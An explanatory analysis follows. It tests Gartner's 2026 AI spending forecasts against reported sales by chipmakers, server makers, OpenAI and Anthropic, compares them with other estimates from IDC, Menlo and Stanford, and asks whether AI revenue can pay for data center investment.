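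Payments for AI agents and assistants are a better guide to what consumers choose to spend on AI. Gartner expects this market, nearly all of it consumer products, to reach $30 billion in 2026, about a thirteenth of its forecast for GenAI smartphones. According to Shepherd, Gartner expects the market to grow by 123% in 2027, far faster than spending on devices. The $30 billion understates how much people use AI, because many use free versions of chatbots.

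## Do companies' reported sales in 2026 agree with the forecast?

Companies' reported sales have mostly been higher than Gartner forecast, but they can be compared with only about a third of the January total, the part that covers chips, servers, rented computing and AI models. Sellers' accounts have no matching figure for the other two-thirds, which is mainly services, software, phones and PCs.

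| Part of the forecast | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | Estimate from sellers' figures ($ billion) | January forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers | 422 | 435 to 590 | Too low |
| Chips and network equipment | about 370 | 430 to 455 | Too low |
| Rented AI computing | about 38 | probably over 42 | Probably too low |
| AI models | 26 | up to 88, depending on classification | Probably too low |
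| AI services | 589 | none | Untestable |
| AI software | 452 | none | Untestable |
| AI phones and PCs | about 538 | none | Untestable |
| Other markets | 94 | none | Untestable |

For January, the server figure comes from the client edition, and the figures for rented computing, phones and PCs come from the September 2025 forecast. Subtracting these from January's infrastructure figure leaves about $370 billion for chips and network equipment.

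None of the testable parts was clearly about right in January. Gartner's November figure for servers, $528 billion, does fit the sales.

### Chips

Nvidia sells far more AI chips than any other company. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its data center sales were $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Gartner had forecast in January that spending on AI-optimized servers would grow by 49% in 2026.

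Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its quarters don't match the calendar year that Gartner uses. The last column of this table shows how much of each quarter's sales counts toward 2026, based on how many of the quarter's days fall in that year.

| Nvidia quarter ending | Data center sales ($ billion) | Part in calendar 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 62.3 | 17 |
| 26 April 2026 | about 75 | 75 |
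| 26 July 2026 | about 89 | 89 |
| 25 October 2026 | 107.6 | 108 |
| 31 January 2027 | about 121 | 83 |
| Total | | about 370 |

The July figure is 93% of Nvidia's total sales of $96.2 billion, on the assumption that data centers made up the same share as in October. The April figure is the midpoint between the figures for the quarters before and after it. Sales probably rose every quarter, so an error in the April figure could change the total by about $14 billion at most.

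Nvidia expects total sales of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the last quarter of its fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That quarter has an extra week. Treating Nvidia's fiscal year as calendar 2026 would overstate the year's sales by about $20 billion.

Data center sales to hyperscalers in the October quarter rose about 71% from a year earlier, to $60.1 billion. Sales to other customers, including neoclouds and ordinary companies, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. This supports Gartner's view that neoclouds are an important part of the boom.

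Broadcom, which helps hyperscalers make their own AI chips, and AMD, which sells processors that compete with Nvidia's, are much smaller. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026), which covers the AI sales of 68 companies as of May 2026, reports annualized sales of about $34 billion for Broadcom's AI chips and about $23 billion for AMD's data center business.

Both companies' sales would add $57 billion to Nvidia's total if they stayed at those levels all year, or about $85 billion if they grew as fast as Nvidia's. The three companies together would then sell $430 billion to $455 billion in 2026, 16% to 23% more than the January forecast implies for chips and network equipment. The comparison includes network equipment because Nvidia's sales do.

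The November forecast implies about $455 billion for the same items. That looks like a very good match, assuming phone and PC spending stayed at the level Gartner forecast in September 2025. Gartner's last separate forecast for chips, $268 billion for 2026, was clearly too low. Nvidia alone had sold about $290 billion of data center products by late October, or about $240 billion excluding network equipment, if that was a sixth of the total.

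### Servers

Dell, Supermicro and HPE sell AI servers under their own names. In May their AI sales were running at about $73 billion a year, according to Dubach, with Dell at $36 billion and Supermicro at $33 billion. That is 17% of Gartner's January figure for servers and 14% of its November figure. The $73 billion leaves out other sellers, mainly contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build servers to order for hyperscalers.

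Chip sales are a better test, because a server normally costs more than the chips inside it. Chip sales and server sales overlap, so the estimate below starts from chip sales alone and works out what the finished servers would cost.

The share of a server's price that pays for chips is uncertain. In Gartner's forecasts for 2030, chip sales equal about two-thirds of server sales, but Dubach's figures imply a larger share. Dell, Supermicro, HPE and the network equipment maker Arista were selling $77 billion of AI products a year, and Dubach estimates that only about $11 billion of this was value they had added. The other 86% paid for products the chip companies had already counted as sales.

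A chip that Nvidia sells in December may not reach a data center until March, so the table gives the implied server spending in 2026 with and without a three-month delay.

| Chips' share of the server's price | No delay ($ billion) | Three-month delay ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 550 to 590 | 485 to 510 |
| 86% | 500 to 530 | 435 to 455 |

The two-thirds row excludes network equipment, which is assumed to be a sixth of Nvidia's data center sales. The 86% row includes it, as Dubach's calculation does.

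All four estimates are above January's $422 billion, though the lowest is only 3% higher. November's $528 billion is well within their range. So the sales support Gartner's decision to raise the forecast, but we can't tell from them whether it should have added $50 billion or $150 billion.

Gartner counts servers worldwide, but Nvidia's outlook assumes no sales of data center processors to China, so the estimate misses most servers with Chinese chips. This lowers the estimate, while AMD's data center sales raise it because they include processors for ordinary servers.

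### OpenAI and Anthropic against the models line

Gartner's forecasts of 2026 spending on AI models have ranged from $26 billion to $33 billion, and the latest implies about $28 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop ChatGPT and Claude, took in $27 billion between them in the third quarter alone.

| Revenue in 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter at recent pace | Year |
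|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 17 to 20 | 50 to 53 |
| Both | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 30 to 33 | 85 to 88 |

Anthropic published its results in October and November, when it filed to list its shares. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, 13 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from people who know what it told investors. Dina (2026) collects these reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from its reported growth of 18% in the second quarter.

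The fourth-quarter figures are projections. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, or $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's lower figure is the same as its third-quarter figure. Its higher figure is based on an estimate by Sacra, which researches private companies, that its annualized revenue was $80 billion in October.

Both companies' annualized revenue is much higher than their revenue for the calendar year. Their combined annualized revenue had reached about $130 billion in the fall, roughly 50% more than they are likely to take in during 2026. Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue by multiplying its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes.

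Annualized revenue is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, as if that month had lasted all year. Suppose a company sells $1 billion in January and its monthly sales rise by $100 million every month, reaching $2.1 billion in December. It takes in $18.6 billion over the year, but its annualized revenue in December is $25.2 billion. Only the $18.6 billion can be compared with Gartner's forecast, because the forecast covers a whole year.

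Annualized revenue can also depend heavily on one good month, so the quarterly figures are safer to use. If OpenAI's $50 billion was based on September, its revenue was about $4.2 billion that month, compared with an average of $2.9 billion in July and August. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than the annualized figure OpenAI had given investors a month before.

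### Could Gartner be counting the revenue elsewhere?

The two companies sell more than access to models, so some of their revenue probably belongs in Gartner's other markets. Gartner has not published a list of the products it counts in each market. The table separates the known facts from the assumptions each explanation requires.

| Possible explanation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions are in a separate market | Gartner added consumer agents and assistants in July | That market includes ChatGPT subscriptions |
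| Business products count as software | Gartner counts Microsoft's Copilot as software | It treats business versions of ChatGPT and Claude the same way |
| Sales through cloud companies count elsewhere | Amazon and Google handle a large part of Anthropic's sales | Gartner puts those sales in another market |
| Sales to other software companies don't count | Gartner calls the figure "end-user spending" | Some large customers resell the models inside their own products |

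Consumer subscriptions explain part of the gap. Consumers and businesses each provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, and business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Based on those figures, consumers would pay OpenAI about $19 billion in 2026. That would fit within the $30 billion that Gartner now forecasts for agents and assistants, a market its January forecast did not include.

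Even with the new line, Gartner's forecast for models and assistants comes to $58 billion for all sellers worldwide, while OpenAI and Anthropic alone are on course for sales of $85 billion to $88 billion. Advertising, which Gartner does not count, explains little of the difference, since Landymore reports that OpenAI's ad sales were running at only $1 billion a year in August. At least $26 billion of the two companies' sales must therefore be in another market or missing from the forecast.

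Much of it most likely falls under AI software. That category has two parts: chatbots, which fits ChatGPT for businesses, and agentic AI, which fits Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Gartner forecasts $458 billion for AI software in 2026, so another $26 billion would be only 6% of that. This placement is an inference, and it works less well for customers who pay to use a model directly in their own systems.

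Many of those customers buy through a cloud company. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, according to the draft filing cited in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. For some of its partners' sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who estimates that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. The figures in the draft filing give a reduction of 7.5% (16% of 47%), which is within that range.

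For 2026 the reduction would be $3 billion to $5 billion, too little to explain the gap. It may also be the wrong adjustment, because a measure of end-user spending should include the whole $100. On that basis, OpenAI's revenue would be the figure to adjust, and it would go up.

Anthropic's sales through cloud companies also make Gartner's $28 billion forecast for AI models look too low. If they still make up 47% of Anthropic's sales, they will come to about $24 billion in 2026. Customers who buy this way are mostly paying for access to models, which is what Gartner's figure is supposed to measure. That would leave only about $4 billion for direct access to Claude, OpenAI's sales to software developers, Google's Gemini and every Chinese model.

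Gartner might instead count the cloud sales as rented computing, but it forecasts only $42 billion for that market in 2026. Anthropic's sales would have to make up more than half of that amount.

Leaving out customers who resell the models could also account for part of the gap. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 龙. If both were software companies that resell Claude inside their own products, and their share has not changed, they would provide about $12 billion of its revenue in 2026. But the filing, as reported, does not identify them, and they could just as well be companies that don't resell Claude, such as large banks.

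Classification probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was only about a third of what Gartner estimates the world spent on models that year. In 2026 its revenue will be nearly twice Gartner's figure for the whole model market. Unless Anthropic's mix of products changed enormously, Gartner must have missed much of the company's growth.

Gartner's mistake in January was understandable, since few forecasters would have expected a company's revenue to grow more than tenfold. The July forecast is harder to defend, because Gartner cut its figure shortly after a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue rose 144%.

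Anthropic had not yet published that result, and prices were under pressure, as Gartner's clients may have been reporting. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

If the $26 billion or more is not in any of Gartner's markets, its total for AI spending in 2026 is only about 1% too low. Readers who use the models line to estimate how much developers earn will be much further off.

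### Rented computing

Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest buyers of rented computing, is another check on Gartner's forecast for that market. Their combined operating costs in the second and third quarters were about $66 billion, calculated from figures that Dina and Nolan report. If two-thirds of that was rent for AI computing, the two companies spent about $44 billion on it in six months, more than Gartner expects all customers to spend in the whole year.

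The two-thirds share is an assumption. Operating costs also include salaries and the commissions that Anthropic pays to cloud companies, and OpenAI's figure leaves out some expenses. But even if rent were only about a third of their costs, the two companies would account for half of Gartner's market in six months. ABC News reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, which suggests that its bill will keep rising.

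Gartner may exclude long contracts for data centers that a supplier builds for a single customer, in which case the forecast line covers only part of what AI companies pay for computing. Otherwise, the line is probably much too low.

The line may also include some rent twice. According to Dubach, CoreWeave had sales of $5.1 billion in 2025 and received 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which rented the capacity to its own customers. A correct total of what final users pay would exclude Microsoft's payments to CoreWeave.

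### Software, services and devices

Software companies disclose very little about their AI sales. As of May, Dubach could find $21 billion a year in AI revenue from software applications, including $800 million from Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building AI agents, and $400 million from Workday's AI products. Gartner's January forecast for AI software was 21 times Dubach's total.

That difference doesn't show that Gartner is wrong, because US accounting rules do not require software companies to report AI revenue separately. A company could have billions of dollars in sales that Gartner classes as AI and report no AI revenue.

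Consulting firms' announcements present a similar problem, because their total would mostly reflect how the firms label their work. Gartner's forecasts for services and software have been stable since January, but that is not independent evidence that they are right.

Phone and PC sales can't be compared directly with the forecast. AI phones and PCs are easy to identify because they have an NPU, but companies generally report sales of all phones or all PCs together. Gartner has not published separate figures for AI devices since September 2025. Testing this part of the forecast would therefore require estimates of both actual AI device sales and Gartner's forecast for them.

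## Why do other estimates of AI spending differ so much?

Estimates of AI spending differ mainly because they cover different things. Even Gartner publishes two figures for 2026, one about 40 times the other. Its January total of $2.528 trillion covers every market it classes as AI, while its $64 billion figure covers only what end users pay for AI platforms and models, as Dolejš (2026) reports in *Raketový boom AI pokračuje*, a Czech news article.

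The market research firm IDC has two series. One is a guide to AI spending, which IDC's research chief presented in *The AI Supercycle* (Whalen, 2026). The other tracks AI infrastructure, and its forecast was updated in July (IDC, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index measures investment in AI companies. *AI Spending in 2026* (Digital Applied, 2026), an article by a digital agency, reports the index's latest figures. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates what businesses spend on generative AI, most recently in *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

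| Estimate | Amount ($ billion) | Year | What it covers | How its publisher gathers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's January total | 2,528 | 2026 (forecast) | Sales in eight markets worldwide, including phones and PCs | Vendors' sales, projected market by market |
| IDC's spending guide | about 940 | 2026 (forecast) | AI infrastructure, platforms, applications and services worldwide | Vendors' market shares, surveys of resellers and data on companies' purchases |
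| IDC's infrastructure tracker | 497 | 2026 (forecast) | Servers and storage for AI worldwide | Data on the server and storage markets, divided by type of work |
| Stanford's AI Index | 581 | 2025 | Investment in AI companies worldwide, including acquisitions | Deals in a database kept by the analytics firm Quid |
| Menlo's estimate | 37 | 2025 | Generative AI products that businesses buy | A market model and a survey of 495 US decision-makers |

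### IDC and Gartner roughly agree about servers

IDC's tracker is the easiest to compare with Gartner's forecast. According to Fernandez (2026), it uses a "workload-based view" of the server and storage markets, so IDC separates the equipment that runs AI from the rest. IDC (2026) put spending in 2025 at $318 billion, more than twice the $153 billion it recorded for 2024. Servers made up 97.6% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 and storage the other 2.4%. That quarter's figures therefore include no network equipment, although Digital Applied lists it as part of the tracker.

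If servers' share stayed the same all year, IDC's figure for AI servers in 2025 was about $310 billion, while Gartner's January forecast implied about $283 billion. For 2026, IDC's July forecast implies about $485 billion, and Gartner's November forecast is $528 billion. The two firms' estimates are within about 10% of each other in both years, but both firms probably rely on many of the same companies' accounts, so the estimates are not fully independent.

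Spending has to speed up to reach IDC's 2026 forecast of $497 billion. First-quarter spending was $89.7 billion, up 33% from a year earlier, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, but almost unchanged from the previous quarter. It has to average about $136 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. That is plausible, since Nvidia's quarterly data center sales rose by more than 40% between April and October.

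### IDC's spending guide

Whalen reports that businesses will spend $400 billion on AI platforms and services in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2029. A chart in the same presentation gives totals of $940 billion and $2.1 trillion, apparently for those two years. Subtracting business spending leaves $540 billion for infrastructure in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2029. The tracker's forecasts at the time were similar, at $487 billion and over $1 trillion, which supports this reading of the chart.

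The next table compares the guide with Gartner's January forecast, on the assumption that the $400 billion covers everything except infrastructure. The figures for phones and PCs are Gartner's from September 2025.

| 2026 ($ billion) | Gartner | IDC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs | 538 | 0 | 538 |
| Servers, chips, network equipment and rented computing | 829 | 540 | 289 |
| Software, services and other markets | 1,161 | 400 | 761 |
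| Total | 2,528 | 940 | 1,588 |

Nearly half of the gap is in software and services. Gartner counts the full price of existing software with new AI features, which could explain much of this, but IDC also has a category for "AI-enabled applications", and Whalen does not explain how much of their price counts. The gap in data center equipment is about as large as Gartner's $268 billion forecast for chips, many of which Gartner apparently counts again as part of servers.

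The total in IDC's guide has also grown quickly. An older edition put AI spending in 2025 at $307 billion, less than a third of the apparent total for 2026. The world's AI spending can hardly have tripled in a year, since IDC expects spending on AI infrastructure to grow by about 56% in 2026, so IDC must have widened its definition or raised its estimates. A separate IDC forecast, *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025), already implied about $430 billion for 2025, since it projected that spending would grow by 31.9% a year to $1.3 trillion in 2029.

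The latest European figures also suggest that $307 billion is out of date. Gibson (2026), in *European AI spend on track for $470bn by 2030*, reports that IDC expects growth of 35% a year from 2025, which implies that Europe spent about $105 billion that year. That would be a third of the old world total, which is hard to believe when the US alone made up 77% of spending on AI infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. Europe's share of the newer total in 2026 would be a more plausible 15%.

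### What businesses choose to buy

Menlo's estimate of $37 billion for 2025 is more than three times its estimate of $11.5 billion for 2024. Applications such as coding tools and office assistants account for $19 billion of the 2025 total. Businesses spent another $12.5 billion on direct access to models, $4 billion on training infrastructure, and $1.5 billion on tools for managing the data that models use.

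Tully and colleagues leave out chips, cloud companies' services for running models, and AI features in existing software. Menlo's estimate therefore counts a company's subscription to ChatGPT's business version but not an assistant added to its accounting program. This makes the estimate a much better guide than Gartner's total to what businesses deliberately buy. However, it understates demand, because some companies want the AI in software they already use.

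Menlo combined the survey answers with a model of the market that draws on public information and press reports. The $37 billion total may include spending in other countries, although Dubach describes it as US spending only. Menlo says only that its survey sample was limited to the US, and it compares the total with the global market for online software.

For model access, Menlo's $12.5 billion is close to Gartner's January estimate of $14.4 billion worldwide. Menlo's figure may be slightly too high. Menlo estimates that Anthropic earned 40% of what businesses spent on language models, which would be $5 billion if that share applies to the $12.5 billion, but Anthropic's entire revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion. Menlo has an interest in strong figures because it is an investor in Anthropic and argues in its report that AI is a boom rather than a bubble. But the discrepancy could also arise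 if Menlo used sales from late in the year, when Anthropic was growing fast.

### What investors put into AI companies

According to Digital Applied, Stanford's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at $581 billion in 2025, up from $253 billion in 2024. That figure measures deals, so it isn't comparable to sales of servers or software.

About $345 billion of that was private investment, such as venture capital. The other $236 billion came mostly from acquisitions and purchases of minority stakes. When one company buys another, the money usually goes to the previous owners and does not pay for new servers or staff, so the $345 billion is the better measure of how much new capital AI companies raised. US companies received $286 billion of it, or 83%.

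Adding Stanford's total to Gartner's would count some dollars twice, once when an AI developer raises them from investors and again when it spends them on computing.

### From $1,478 billion to $37 billion

Dubach has tried to connect several of these estimates for 2025. He starts with Gartner's September 2025 total and, at each step, removes whatever the next estimate excludes, until he reaches Menlo's figure.

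| Estimate for 2025 | Amount ($ billion) | Removed to reach it | What the step removes | Basis for the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's total | 1,478 | | | |
| IDC's older spending guide | 307 | 1,171 | Phones and PCs, and much of the hardware, software and services | Gartner's device figures; the rest is mostly Dubach's judgment |
| Sum of vendors' AI revenue | 123 | 184 | Resellers' margins, consulting, regional price differences and AI sales that vendors do not disclose | Dubach's estimates |
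| Revenue backed by filings or executives' statements | 63 | 60 | Most private companies' revenue, outside estimates, and the net sales of server makers and CoreWeave | Mostly companies' figures and press reports |
| Menlo's estimate | 37 | 26 | Non-US sales, older kinds of AI and a small amount of consumer spending | Dubach's estimates |

The reconciliation correctly lists several causes of the gap, but its individual amounts are much less reliable than they appear in the table. Both of its starting points have also changed, since Gartner's later totals cover more and IDC's $307 billion comes from an older edition. According to Digital Applied, Gartner has warned that comparisons with its earlier estimates "are not meaningful" because it added cybersecurity, agents and AI data.

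In his article, Dubach gets from Gartner's estimate to IDC's by deducting $389 billion for phones and PCs, about $200 billion for services, $268 billion for servers, and $232 billion for software and other items. These deductions add up to $1,089 billion, not the $1,171 billion he states, and would leave $389 billion instead of $307 billion. His full report deducts $282 billion for services, which brings the total to $1,171 billion.

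However, $282 billion was Gartner's total for AI services that year, and IDC's $307 billion also includes services. Dubach puts IDC's total at roughly 57% software, 24% hardware and 24% services. These shares add up to 105%, so they are scaled down to 100% for the last column below, which shows each part of Gartner's total minus the matching part of IDC's.

| Deduction ($ billion) | Dubach's article | Dubach's full report | Using IDC's shares |
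|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and PCs | 389 | 389 | 389 |
| Services | 200 | 282 | 212 |
| Data center hardware | 268 | 268 | 425 |
| Software and other | 232 | 232 | 146 |
| Total | 1,089 | 1,171 | 1,172 |

Dubach includes chips and rented computing under "software and other", while the last column counts them as hardware. When they are counted as hardware, data center hardware accounts for more of the gap than phones and PCs do. Gartner's separate line for chips is $209 billion, equal to about half of the $425 billion.

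**From IDC to vendors' revenue.** The next $184 billion covers money that customers pay but AI vendors do not report as AI revenue. Dubach estimates, without giving sources, $40 billion to $60 billion for resellers' margins, $60 billion to $80 billion for consulting, $20 billion to $30 billion for regional price differences, and $15 billion to $25 billion for AI sales that large companies do not disclose. These add up to $135 billion to $195 billion, so $184 billion is possible but above the $165 billion midpoint.

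The years don't match either. IDC's figure covers 2025, but much of the vendor sum is annualized revenue from early 2026. Dubach includes $19 billion for Anthropic, about four times its 2025 revenue. A sum for calendar 2025 would be well below $123 billion, which would widen the gap with IDC's figure.

To avoid double counting, Dubach also removes an estimated $11 billion of overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI and $7 billion between Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell its models. The $11 billion is within the range of bank analysts' estimates, while he describes the $7 billion as his own assumption.

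Dubach gets from $123 billion to $63 billion by keeping only revenue that companies reported in filings or that executives stated in dollars on calls with investors. This excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not published accounts at the time. Microsoft, at $26 billion, and Amazon's cloud business, at $15 billion, make up almost two-thirds of the $63 billion. A broader version, which adds server makers' margins and CoreWeave's sales to customers other than Microsoft, comes to about $72.5 billion.

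The $26 billion for Microsoft is its reported $37 billion minus the $11 billion overlap with OpenAI. But this total no longer includes OpenAI's own revenue, so adding the $11 billion back would not count it twice, and would raise the total from $63 billion to about $74 billion. Dubach's article says he also subtracts the $7 billion Anthropic overlap here, but the company figures in his full report add up to $63 billion only if nothing is subtracted from Amazon's $15 billion.

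The article gets from $63 billion to Menlo's $37 billion by subtracting $15 billion to $20 billion for sales outside the US, $8 billion to $12 billion for older kinds of AI, and a small amount for consumers. The deduction for foreign sales is doubtful if Menlo's estimate is not limited to the US.

A more basic problem is that Menlo's figure and Dubach's remaining $63 billion cover largely different sales. Menlo includes sales by OpenAI and Anthropic, which Dubach removed in the previous step, and excludes cloud companies' services for running models, which supply much of the $63 billion. Dubach concedes that "some of this convergence is coincidental", but he still presents the estimates as circles that fit inside one another, even though Menlo's does not fit inside the $63 billion.

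### Which figure suits which question?

A company that makes cooling equipment for AI servers and wants to know how fast its customers' market is growing should use IDC's tracker or Gartner's separate figure for servers. Gartner's November total for all AI spending is about five times its server figure, and most of the difference is unrelated to cooling servers.

A startup that sells AI tools to law firms needs a much narrower estimate. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $650 million on AI products for legal work in 2025. Gartner's January estimate of $283 billion for AI software that year is over 400 times as large and includes products that law firms would never buy. A government comparing how much capital AI companies raise in different countries should use Stanford's figures for private investment, which neither Gartner nor IDC measures.

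Dubach recommends using the revenue that companies have disclosed to judge whether AI can cover the cost of data centers. He recommends Gartner's total for judging whether AI is changing the economy, since it includes what people pay for phones and other products with AI features. The second recommendation is weak because Gartner's total also rises when phones that people would have bought anyway gain AI features.

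Digital Applied's article warns readers against mixing estimates with different definitions, but then does so itself. It divides Gartner's May forecast of $2.59 trillion in AI spending by Gartner's forecast of all IT spending and concludes that AI accounts for "roughly 41%" of IT spending. This is not a true share, because only the AI total includes chips sold to server makers. The Next Platform's similar figure has the same problem. Digital Applied's article also describes the $2.59 trillion as what organizations will spend on AI, although about a fifth of it is for phones and PCs, which mostly go to consumers.

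AI's share of IT spending is much lower in IDC's figures. Whalen puts the IT market at $4.2 trillion in 2025 and expects it to grow 9.4% in 2026, to about $4.6 trillion. If all of IDC's $940 billion of AI spending falls within that market, AI's share is about 20%.

Neither percentage is a sensible target for an ordinary company's budget. For a retailer with $10 million to spend on technology, the 41% would mean spending $4.1 million on AI, and IDC's figures would mean $2 million. More than half of IDC's total is infrastructure, most of which cloud companies and AI developers buy, and a typical retailer has no reason to match their spending on servers.

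## Can revenue from AI pay for the spending?

AI revenue can plausibly pay for the data centers that the largest American companies are building in 2026 and 2027, but it is much less likely to pay for everything that AI providers plan to build by 2030. Gartner expects data center owners to fall at least $4.9 trillion short of the revenue they need by then. Goldman Sachs is more optimistic, partly because its calculation covers only two years of construction.

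A spending forecast can't show whether AI revenue will cover the spending, because it counts what buyers pay, not what they earn afterward. If a cloud company buys a server for $100,000, Gartner adds $100,000 to AI spending whether the company rents the server out every day or leaves it idle. Goldman Sachs's projection of AI construction has the same limit. Goldman starts from the sales Wall Street expects Nvidia to make and works out what data centers and power the chips would need. It arrives at $7.6 trillion from 2026 through 2031, but says the method "does not attempt to forecast AI adoption or end-market demand".

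In January 2026, CIO Dive quoted Gartner's Lovelock as saying there was "not a problem with the revenue that's going to flow into AI". By September, he had helped write a Gartner study that found a very large revenue problem. The two positions can both be true, because companies that sell AI can take in a lot of money while too little of it reaches the companies that own the data centers.

### Gartner's calculation

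Gartner (2026) published the main results on 14 October, a month after clients received the study. *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026) lists Will Sommer and Mark McDonald as Lovelock's co-authors.

Gartner expects AI providers to invest $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. It assumes that investors will not accept less than a 12% return on invested capital, which is a year's profit divided by the money tied up in the business. To cover the spending, the cost of financing it and that return, data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. But Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of revenue that it can attribute to AI data centers.

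The client version continues to 2032, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $4.05T AI forecast and Forrester’s Predictions 2027* (2026).

| | Through 2030 | Through 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed | $8.5 trillion | over $14 trillion |
| Revenue expected | at most $3.6 trillion | at most $8 trillion |
| Shortfall | at least $4.9 trillion | over $6 trillion |
| Assets exposed to impairment | over $3.5 trillion | over $4 trillion |

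The shortfall keeps growing after 2030, but more slowly. Gartner does not expect owners to achieve a 12% return before the end of 2032.

Assets "exposed to impairment" are ones that companies might have to write down, so the $3.5 trillion is not a forecast of losses. The figure depends on AI providers investing at their current pace.

### What one server has to earn

A hypothetical server shows how such figures are calculated. A cloud company buys it for $100,000 and spends $5,000 a year on electricity and upkeep. If the server lasts five years, it loses $20,000 of its value each year. The company has an average of $50,000 tied up in the server, since its value falls from $100,000 to nothing, and a 12% return on that average is $6,000 a year. To cover all three amounts, the server has to bring in $31,000 a year, ignoring tax.

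| Required return | Yearly revenue needed, five-year life | Yearly revenue needed, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25,000 | $38,300 |
| 12% | $31,000 | $44,300 |
| 15% | $32,500 | $45,800 |

The revenue needed depends far more on the server's useful life than on the required return. Shortening that life from five years to three raises the revenue needed for a 12% return by 43%, while raising the required return from 12% to 15% adds only 5%.

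Nobody knows yet how long the newest AI chips will stay profitable. *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, a Chinese news article by 赵, reports that some skeptics think three years, and that they point to Nvidia's release of a new generation every year. An old chip may still work, but customers will pay less for it if a new one does the same job with less electricity.

Falling rents can also cause an impairment. After three years, the server has a book value of $40,000. If rents have fallen so far that it will earn only $20,000 above its running costs in its last two years, the company has to write off the other $20,000. The write-off reduces reported profit but uses no cash, because the company paid for the server three years earlier.

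### Is the $4.9 trillion gap too large?

Gartner's $8.5 trillion is only $1 trillion more than the capital spending it has to cover. This suggests that, in the calculation, owners have to earn back by the end of 2030 nearly everything they have spent by then, including the cost of servers installed that December.

A rough check supports this reading. It assumes that AI capital spending rises from $0.5 trillion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2030, which fits Gartner's total of $7.5 trillion, and that everything bought loses its value evenly over five years.

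| | All spending through 2030 ($ trillion) | Only the value used up by 2030 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to recover | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 12% return on the money tied up | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Revenue needed | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The first column comes close to Gartner's figure. The second column is a fairer standard, because equipment bought in 2029 and 2030 will still have most of its useful life left. By that standard, the shortfall is about $1.4 trillion, plus whatever owners pay for electricity, staff and tax. The $3.6 trillion of revenue Gartner expects would just replace the value used up and leave nothing for investors.

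This gap is much smaller than the one in the headlines, but it would still be a poor result for an investment of $7.5 trillion. It would narrow further if the calculation allowed for buildings lasting longer than five years, and widen if chips lasted only three.

In this example, the owners would still have $3.9 trillion of assets on their books at the end of 2030. Gartner says over $3.5 trillion could be exposed to impairment, so it seems to consider most of those assets at risk.

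### Why most AI revenue goes elsewhere

Most companies that sell AI own few data centers or none, a business model that Gartner calls "asset-light". A software company can rent computing power or pay for access to another company's model. A consulting firm can help a client set up AI without owning servers itself.

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI research tool. The tool's maker pays $40 of that to a model developer, and the developer pays $25 to the cloud company that runs the model. Only $25 of the $100 spent on AI helps pay for the data center. The rest goes to programmers, salespeople and profit at the other two companies.

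In 2026 the largest model developers are passing on much more than that. OpenAI and Anthropic may have spent about as much on computing in the second and third quarters as they took in from customers, with investors covering their other costs. Data center owners benefit as long as investors are willing to continue this.

AI companies could keep more of the revenue by owning everything from data centers to applications, which the industry calls the full stack. "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be," Sommer told Bloomberg, according to Dina.

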